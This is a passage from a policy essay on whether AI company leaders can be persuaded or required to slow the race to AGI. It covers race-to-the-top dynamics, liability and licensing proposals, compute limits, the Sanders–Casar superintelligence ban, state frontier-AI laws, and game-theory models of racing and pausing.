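Amodei's theory is that companies copy a rival's safety practices when those practices draw recruits away from them, so it relies on envy more than shame. He says rivals take an interest "almost without fail", and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that this "race to the top" doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, and that it works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead.

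The evidence is his own account of Anthropic's recruiting, but the mechanism is plausible. However, a rival gains by copying a practice only if the staff and customers it attracts are worth more than what it gives up. That could easily be true of publishing a risk report or letting researchers study alignment. It probably wouldn't be true of forgoing the next model, since most people who join a frontier company presumably want to work on frontier models, and many customers want the best model.

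The race to the top could therefore make every company somewhat safer and still leave all of them racing to build AGI. It might help with a halt indirectly, because companies that copied one another's methods of monitoring and outside inspection could more easily check whether a rival had kept a promise to stop.

### Motivated reasoning and selection

All five approaches have to work on people who are paid, often extremely well, to keep developing AGI. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* suggests that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgment, and overestimate how much they will influence their colleagues. They can't all be right about their influence, because some of them must be the ones who are influenced.

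Bagiński and Buteau describe how this could happen to someone who joins a company to make it safer. Each compromise looks reasonable given the previous one, until the person no longer hopes to change the company, only to be better than whoever would replace them. Bagiński and Buteau suggest that anyone considering such a job ask how surprised they would be if they later quit with regret, or stayed and got along but no longer pushed very hard.

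Leaders can acknowledge the danger of AGI and still engage in motivated reasoning. Alexander quotes Altman as saying that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Believing that their own company lowers the risk is more useful to leaders than denying the danger, because the danger then becomes a reason to keep going. This belief is also very hard to test, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the company. Leaders who profit from it might still be right, but their confidence isn't good evidence that they are.

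Selection is a separate problem that would exist even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Coxon decided that the race was reckless and left Anthropic. Each time someone like him leaves, the remaining staff are on average more willing to accept the risk. People who stay and become more cautious may also lose influence over what the company does. An advocate could then convince one person after another without changing the company. Telling worried employees to quit makes the selection worse. *Do you work at an AI lab?* asks employees to resign. One person who replied to it puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 50% but advises them to stay, arguing that their replacements would care less and that staff may one day need to press their bosses for a pause.

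*Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* proposes giving up on people who are on the industry's "money and glory payroll" and appealing to the public instead.

AI leaders have a stronger personal reason to listen to warnings about their industry than oil executives do. An oil executive can expect to be rich and will probably die of old age before the worst effects of warming arrive, whereas wealth wouldn't protect an AI executive from human extinction. Critics often compare the two groups because nobody expects oil executives to close their companies when a climate scientist makes a good argument. In one way AI is worse, because many of the leading experts on its dangers work for the companies that build it.

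AI leaders share in the danger, so they have a good reason to want a rule that stops everyone, though not necessarily a reason to stop alone, as the Alphabet scenario showed.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a response to Alexander's essay, points out that AI companies and their safety-minded critics mostly share the hope of a technological utopia, with AI as the best tool for building it, whereas environmentalists and oil companies share no such hope. This makes conversation easier, but it may make it harder to persuade executives to accept a halt, because critics are asking them to put off something both groups want.

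### What would count as evidence

These theories can be hard to tell apart after the fact. If a chief executive slows development after an alarming incident, the cause might be the evidence, a private conversation, a threatened resignation or fear of regulation. But the theories make different predictions about what will happen first and how far the slowdown will go.

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
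|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence of danger is enough | A company stops after a serious warning and stays stopped while rivals continue | Leaders accept the warning but resume, or refuse to stop alone |
| Private outreach | A company changes a specific decision soon after the conversations, before outside pressure builds | Leaders agree in private and carry on as before |
| Public honesty | Staff speak out, then leaders do, then companies make joint commitments | Leaders openly call the race reckless and keep racing |
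| Stigma | Companies have to pay more to recruit, then lose staff, investors and suppliers | Public hostility grows while hiring and funding continue easily |
| Race to the top | Rivals copy safety practices that attract recruits, without needing a law | Rivals ignore those practices, or drop them when they become expensive |

Only the first of these implies that a company will halt and stay halted while its rivals carry on. Public honesty could lead to a halt through an agreement, and stigma could lead to one by cutting off staff and money. Private outreach could produce anything from one unpublished technique to a closed company, depending on who listens. Even if the race to the top works exactly as Amodei describes, the companies will still be building AGI, though more carefully.

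## The case for changing incentives by law

Representative Greg Casar, who had just unveiled a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, told reporters in September 2026 that letting AI companies decide how much risk to run "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Many people who want milder rules share his objection. They think leaders do what their situation rewards, so the law should make it unprofitable for companies to move fast without safety, and should apply to all of them at once.

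Company leaders care most about whether others would be held to the same limits. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that self-regulation can't be a complete solution because "all it takes is the defection of one company". Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). A statute could bind all American companies, though not foreign ones, without an agreement between rivals that might break antitrust law.

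### Fines, liability and insurance

Suppose a safety shortcut is worth $V$ dollars to a company, regulators catch it with probability $d$, and the fine is $F$. A company that cares only about money will take the shortcut unless

$$d \times F > V.$$

For frontier companies, $V$ can be huge. *Keep the Future Human* estimates that AGI would be worth trillions of dollars a year, because it could replace workers one for one. The fines in current laws and bills are tiny by comparison. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, would fine developers at least $1 million a day. At that minimum rate, the $81 billion from Anthropic's share sale would pay for more than 220 years of violations. The bill's ban on deploying an advanced system without complying would have far more effect than its fines.

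Liability makes the penalty grow with the harm. Under a negligence rule, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Amodei wants to keep the existing rules, which are mostly based on negligence, and says that obeying an AI statute should not protect a company from lawsuits. *Keep the Future Human* goes further and proposes strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable.

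Either rule can give a company too little reason to take precautions when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a company has $50 billion to lose and a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, and precautions would cut that chance to 0.2%. The precautions would save the public an average of $1.6 billion a year but save the company only $0.4 billion, because limited liability lets it go bankrupt owing the rest. If the precautions cost $1 billion a year, the company will skip them.

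Compulsory insurance could fix this. If the company had to insure the full $200 billion and the insurer priced the risk accurately, taking the precautions would cut the company's premium from about $2 billion to $0.4 billion, so it would take them. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction. Neither Amodei's principles nor the published summary of the Sanders–Casar bill includes compulsory insurance. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but agrees with Amodei that it isn't enough alone.

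### Permission to train and release

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the United States treat frontier models much like new models of airplane, which airlines can't fly until regulators certify them. Qualified outsiders would test models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's deployment if the risks were unacceptable.

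In November he went further, with five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models. The government can block commercial releases and also internal training and use.
3. Embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly employee-like access, check each company's safety practices.
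4. A waiting period stops a company from immediately using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
5. Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept pace.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei suggests that the waiting period last 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. No lawmaker has yet turned this outline into a bill.

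Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block only deployment. The power over internal training and use extends the government's control to models that haven't been deployed. Under the waiting period, each company would wait the same time after finishing its own model, so the rule would slow the whole field without changing any company's place in it. A leading company could accept this much more easily than stopping alone.

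Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is currently winning the race and already follows many of the practices it wants the government to impose. This raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Amodei acknowledged in September that his calls for regulation attract this accusation.

The evidence that these rules would be regulatory capture is mixed. A legal wait of 60 days would burden Anthropic much more than its voluntary wait of 14 days, and the government could use its new power to stop Anthropic's own training runs. Regulatory capture usually produces rules that burden small competitors, whereas these would exempt them. But a rule that keeps every company in its current position protects the leader, and Karpf is right that the details would matter a great deal.

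Karpf thinks pay would give embedded evaluators a conflict of interest. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the people beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. If the company's funders pay them a competitive salary, they have a reason to be lenient. He compares this arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

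Karpf was responding to Amodei's September plan, which relied on companies to let the evaluators in. Amodei's November principles would make access compulsory, unlike a voluntary White House accord. That would answer part of Karpf's objection, but to answer the rest, the law would also have to settle who pays the evaluators and how soon they may take a job at a company they have inspected.

Regulators may also lack the information to make good decisions. Amodei concedes that they often do, and says Anthropic supported only transparency laws at first because early rules might have missed the real dangers. S. 2938 would address this by making developers give details of a model's training and architecture to an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, though government staff would still have to understand what they received.

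### Limits on computing power

A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe. Keep the Future Human therefore proposes hard limits on the computing power companies can use for AI, alongside safety standards that get stricter as systems become more capable. The limits would directly change companies' incentives, because a company that had reached one couldn't get a larger training run by spending more.

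Limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose a cap allows a tenth of the computing power that some dangerous capability would need today. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, companies will reach that capability under the cap in a little over three years. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the cap or accept that it only delays the capability.

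Senator Sanders's *S. 4214*, introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public. It went to the Senate commerce committee. According to Gizmodo, the bill covers facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, and those with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The moratorium would be a clumsy way to slow AGI, because it would block a new data center for medical software but leave OpenAI free to train a more dangerous model on the chips it already has.

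Companies might respond to limits by moving abroad. Rules on sales are hard to escape this way, since a company in Dubai would still want American customers. Rules on training are easier to escape, unless the law also covers American companies' foreign operations or the chips they would need there. Amodei wants export controls, a block on China's remote use of data centers, and better protection for model weights. Those measures are meant to hold back China and would not by themselves stop an American company from training a model in a friendly country.

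### An outright ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

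The threat of dissolving the company or imprisoning its executives would deter them much more than a fine could. A company that no longer exists can't benefit from winning the race, and an executive can't use the company's money to get out of a prison sentence.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem, though, because it is close to the usual meaning of AGI. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. If Huang is right that AGI has arrived, the bill would outlaw a product OpenAI already sells, and the new department would have to supervise its destruction. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people or to modify their own functions, and someone would have to decide how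 much deception counts.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause if their models' capabilities exceeded their safeguards. It presents the bill as a way to hold them to their word. Anthropic has since moved away from its promise, which is a good argument for making such promises mandatory.

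Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar said some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy, but the domestic pause would begin without one.

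### When safety rules help

A rule that slows everyone down could do more harm than good. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when this would happen. Two developers race through $W$ rounds of work toward a prize $B$. A safe developer pays a cost $c$ each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a speed $s$ greater than 1, so it needs only $W/s$ rounds. But a developer who ignores safety throughout has a probability $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Developers in a simulated population play this game repeatedly and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

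Suppose the prize is close, and much larger than anything a developer earns along the way. Two safe developers share it after $W$ rounds, which gives each of them $B/2W$ per round. Two unsafe developers finish $s$ times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability $1-p_r$. They would both do better by being safe if

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

But an unsafe developer who races a safe one takes the whole prize. For a developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety pays only if

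$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above a 78% risk, developers choose safety without any law. Between 33% and 78%, they race even though they would all be better off if nobody did, so regulation helps. Below 33%, the gain in speed outweighs the risk, and a safety rule only slows useful work.

A 10% chance of disaster would therefore seem to be a case for leaving developers alone. But the model counts only what the racers themselves win and lose. Han and colleagues found that the thresholds stay the same if the racers share the damage between them, but an AI catastrophe would also hurt billions of people outside the race. Suppose it costs outsiders $h$ times the value of the prize. Safety is then better for the world as a whole if

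$$p_r > \frac{1 - 1/s}{1 + h}.$$

With $h = 10$ and the same speed advantage, the lower threshold drops from 33% to 3%. The upper threshold stays at 78%, because developers who care only about their own winnings ignore the harm to outsiders. Regulation would then help across almost the whole range of risks that people in the industry take seriously.

The prize $B$ does not appear in any of these thresholds. A tax that took half of the winner's profits would therefore leave developers just as keen to cut corners, as long as the remaining half was much larger than their ordinary income. In June, Sanders proposed a one-time tax on AI companies' stock to finance a public wealth fund. It would spread the gains from AI but probably wouldn't slow its development. A tax on each unit of computing power would do more to slow it, because a company could reduce its bill by training less.

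Fines have a similar weakness. In a variant of the model, regulators sometimes catch unsafe developers and take away their earnings for that round. This penalty makes a real difference when the prize is distant but hardly matters when it is close. At that point, only each developer's speed matters, which favors a speed limit over a fine.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can change their rivals' speed. They can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows down the developer who takes it. In the model, strong sanctions promoted safety even when they greatly slowed the developer imposing them. When safe developers were willing to stop completely in order to stop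 an unsafe rival, safe development prevailed under all the conditions where regulation was needed.

Rewards worked only when they added more speed to the recipient than they took from the giver. In one of the paper's examples, a safe developer gives up 1.5 units of its own speed to add 3 to another's. With $s = 1.5$, that lowers the risk at which developing safely becomes advantageous from 78% to 44%. Sanctions were usually at least as effective, but very efficient ones also held back developers when the risk was low and speed was beneficial, which rewards never did. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that sanctions are better when it is clearly high.

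Rewards work by helping careful companies finish sooner, which is a drawback for someone who wants a halt. The sanctions in the model come from rival companies, which slow themselves down by imposing them. A government could slow an unsafe company without slowing the safe ones, so the model probably understates what a law could do. With either rewards or sanctions, some company nearly always finishes the race, so the results support safer development more than they support stopping.

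### What the laws in force require

The United States has no federal law that limits frontier development. Three states have passed frontier safety laws, which Amodei describes as transparency legislation, and the European Union has its AI Act. The details below about the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

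| Law | What large frontier developers must do | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Meet similar duties, and undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
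| EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Evaluate the most powerful models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | None on training, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A company may still train as large a model as it likes if it meets the extra duties that apply to such models. The Commission's power to withdraw a model threatens a company's European revenue, but not its internal use of the model elsewhere.

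The state laws change incentives mainly by making it riskier for a company to ignore its published safety framework, since journalists can report the lapse and plaintiffs can use the framework in court. This may make companies more careful, but it gives them little reason to delay training their next model.

### Getting a law through Congress

Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. On that timetable, the audits in Illinois could begin after the harm they are meant to prevent.

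Congress has become more willing to regulate AI but has no quick path to doing so, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of frontier companies but freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would produce only voluntary guidelines, according to Common Dreams.

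The freeze on state laws shows how a safety bill could leave companies with fewer obligations than before. Amodei opposes a broad freeze and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for its own proposals on testing and job losses. Such lobbying may get a law passed sooner, but it also gives a company a large part in writing the rules it must follow. Karpf would rather the government use its existing powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. The agency could do this without a new statute, but only under a willing administration.

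Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The Sanders–Casar bill and the other unpassed federal bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump opposes new controls and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes, and an override would need two-thirds of both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may now be ready to cooperate on safety. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) treats the threat of a veto as a reason to write light-touch rules that the president might sign. Such light rules are unlikely to include a speed limit, let alone a ban.

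Delay normally helps the companies, because they can keep building while lawmakers argue. Sanders has designed both of his restrictive bills to reverse this. One would pause advanced development until the new department finished its rules, and the other would pause data center construction until Congress passed protections. If either bill became law, the companies would have a strong reason to want the next set of rules written quickly.

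## Whether rational competitors must race

If companies would race even when all of them understood the danger, appealing to their leaders won't work and only binding rules can stop them. Economists and philosophers have studied whether they would using game theory, which works out what each player should do given what the others do. They mostly look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A race is very hard to escape if it is the only equilibrium, and easier if a mutual pause is one too.

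### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, which is also one of the simplest. In it, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

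The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the "enmity" between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

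- Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ and losing is worth $s(1 - e)$, a difference of $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability $1/n$, it now runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster. This costs it $\varepsilon/n$.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

whenever $\mu$ is below $en$. Otherwise every team takes full precautions.

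With five teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%, compared with zero for two teams. A team's own safety level affects the chance of disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely with five teams, but lowering safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount as with two.

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, but it gets $s(1 - e)$ by losing. It stops trying when these are equal, at $s = \Delta/e$, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions. For $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the chances of disaster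 are:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67.2% |

These high numbers depend heavily on $e = 1$, which means that a team considers a disaster and a rival's success equally bad. That is a strange preference for someone who thinks a disaster could kill everyone. If a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, $e$ is 0.1. The risk with five teams then falls to zero if teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, about 3% if they know only their own, and about 12% if all capabilities are public. An appeal that convinced leaders that losing is much better than extinction would therefore greatly reduce the risk in this model. It couldn't produce a halt, though, because the teams have no option to stop and one of them always builds the AI.

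### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes "doom" but slows the firm down. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

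UChicago Harris (2026) reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five firms are racing, a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe worth $-200$ to every firm. The expected value of AGI is then $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 200 = -20$, even for the winner. A firm that quits expects $-80$, because the other four carry on and the risk stays at 40%. A firm that stays also has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects $-68$. Each firm therefore stays, though all five would prefer that nobody built AGI.

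Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider several ways to make such a race safer. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. Mergers can help by reducing the number of firms. A public project that puts safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

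Limits on resources such as computing power are less reliable. They always delay AGI, but whether they make it safer depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, firms with more resources spend enough of them on safety to lower the risk of doom, so a limit would raise that risk. Above that number, a limit lowers the risk.

In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds all of them relieves the pressure to keep up. When Amodei asks for a law that would slow Anthropic too, he may be acting in the company's interest without trying to hurt its competitors.

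The result about the number of firms does not hold in every model. An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), analyzes a race in which everyone dies if activity crosses an unknown threshold. In that model, adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. A merger between two of five companies could therefore help or hurt, depending on which model is closer to the truth.

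### How much one company's restraint achieves

A credible commitment by one company may help. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much restraint could help by modeling three labs as they go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on the share of computing power each lab may use for capabilities research, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

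If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk only to 54%, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. In the model, a lab has two bad incentives. It wants the prize for being first, and it ignores the part of the danger that falls on the other labs. When Gan removes the prize before correcting the other incentive, more than 90% of the difference in risk disappears.

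If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Gan accepts that in practice labs would publish more slowly and less completely, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

These figures are not evidence that labs must race. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore helps explain why labs might race that fast, but Gan assumed that they do. The exact numbers affect how large the advantage of a common rule is, but the case for the rule doesn't depend on them.

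### Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this structure in the usual argument for racing but disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing sacrifices safety and makes opponents more likely to race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) accepts that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning that countries in a contest face defeat as an immediate danger and misalignment as a later one. Each side therefore cares more about its relative capability than about safety, and cuts its alignment work to the minimum.

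The game the developers are playing depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Suppose two developers can each build AGI or pause. If both pause, each gets zero. Winning the race has a payoff of $W$, losing to a successful rival has a payoff of $-K$, and a catastrophe has a payoff of $-D$ for each developer. Whoever finishes first causes a catastrophe with probability $p$, and if both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

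If the rival pauses, building alone is worth

$$(1 - p)W - pD.$$

This is worse than pausing when

$$p > \frac{W}{W + D}.$$

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good ($D = W$), the threshold is 50%. It drops to 10% if $D = 9W$ and to 1% if $D = 99W$.

If the rival builds, a developer that pauses gets $-(1 - p)K - pD$, and one that builds gets $(1 - p)(W - K)/2 - pD$. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels. Building is better by $(1 - p)(W + K)/2$, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Here are one developer's payoffs with $W = K = 10$ and $D = 90$:

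| Choices | If $p$ = 5% | If $p$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses and the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5%, the developer does better by building whatever its rival does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 20%, the developer prefers to pause if its rival pauses and build if its rival builds, so the game is a Stag Hunt. A mutual pause becomes an equilibrium, though a mutual race remains one too.

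*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reports a similar result from a model for the research organization RAND. According to Tan's summary in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the Prisoner's Dilemma in their model becomes a coordination game once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

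Some leaders talk as if they were in a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish leader would keep building even if he were certain that everyone else would stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Hassabis has said he would support a pause if everyone else paused, and that Amodei agreed he would prefer that. These answers were easy to give because nobody was offering them that pause.

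The values of $W$ and $D$ also depend on whose welfare a leader counts. For the selfish person in Bostrom's calculation, who hopes to live for 1,400 years, the threshold is about 97%. Someone who gives real weight to eight billion other lives, or to future generations, could easily have a threshold below 1%. Two leaders who agree about the danger could therefore be playing different games. An appeal to conscience works by raising $D$, so it can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, just as evidence about $p$ can.

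### How much trust a pause needs

Convincing a leader that the game is a Stag Hunt does not stop the race, because a leader who expects the other side to build will build too. Let $t$ be the chance, in one developer's eyes, that its rival will pause. Pausing is the better bet if

$$t\,[pD - (1 - p)W] > (1 - t)\,\frac{(1 - p)(W + K)}{2}.$$

The left side is what the developer saves by not building alone, and the right side is what it risks by pausing alone. With the values in the table, a developer that puts the danger at 11% has to be about 90% sure that its rival will pause too. At a danger of 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure, and at 50%, only 11%. Evidence of danger therefore first makes a mutual pause an equilibrium and then lowers the trust it requires.

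Fear of losing makes a pause harder. If $K$ triples to 30, the trust needed for a pause when the danger is 20% rises from 44% to 62%. But $K$ does not appear in $W/(W + D)$, so a greater fear of losing cannot by itself turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

An appeal that persuades one chief executive in private may achieve nothing, since his rivals don't know that he has changed his mind and he doesn't know whether they have. The same argument would be more effective if all of them heard it together and saw each other accept it. Trust is also harder when there are more competitors. If a leader is 90% sure that each of four rivals will pause, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four will pause is 66%.

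Rivals are rarely equal, either. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leading and a lagging superpower that can each pause or race toward superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four possible situations:

- In "Safe Harmony", catastrophe is so costly that both sides pause.
- In "Preemption", both race, because they fear the rival's first-mover advantage more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
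- In "Trust", both would rather pause together than race, but each fears pausing alone.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake.

Pausing is more attractive when the prize for winning is smaller or when it is uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving toward a pause because experts and the public increasingly see AI as dangerous. These opinions are only indirect evidence about governments, which might know what the public thinks and still care more about their rivals.

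An appeal to the leading company is vulnerable because the companies trailing it have the most to gain from ignoring the appeal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind made less safe choices. In its game, two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each. A player who always chooses speed against a safe rival expects 121.6 if no disaster happens, and the safe rival gets 5.4. Two players who always choose speed expect 68 each, again if no disaster happens.

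If players must stick to one of these two strategies, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is below 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both racing and safety are equilibria. Above 92.1%, safety is the only equilibrium, because a disaster wipes out the fast player's winnings but not the safe player's. The safe player would not be protected from a disaster that killed everyone.

### The suicide region

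Tan comes to a much gloomier conclusion from almost the same payoffs. AGI is worth $V$ to the side that deploys it first, costs $I$ to deploy, and turns out to be aligned with probability $\pi$. The other side gets nothing. If the AGI is misaligned, both sides lose $D$. The first to deploy expects

$$\pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I,$$

and the side that gets beaten expects $-(1 - \pi)D$. The loss from catastrophe is in both expressions, so being first is better than being beaten whenever $\pi V > I$, however large $D$ is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

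Deploying has a positive expected value only if $\pi V$ exceeds $I + (1 - \pi)D$. The "suicide region" lies between the two thresholds, where each side rushes to deploy an AGI even though it expects a net loss from doing so. Suppose, using invented values in billions of dollars, that deployment costs 100, a catastrophe would cost each side 5,000, and the AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned. A side that fears being beaten will deploy any AGI worth more than 125, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the AGI is worth more than 1,375. A worse catastrophe would raise the second threshold but not the first, so the suicide region would grow.

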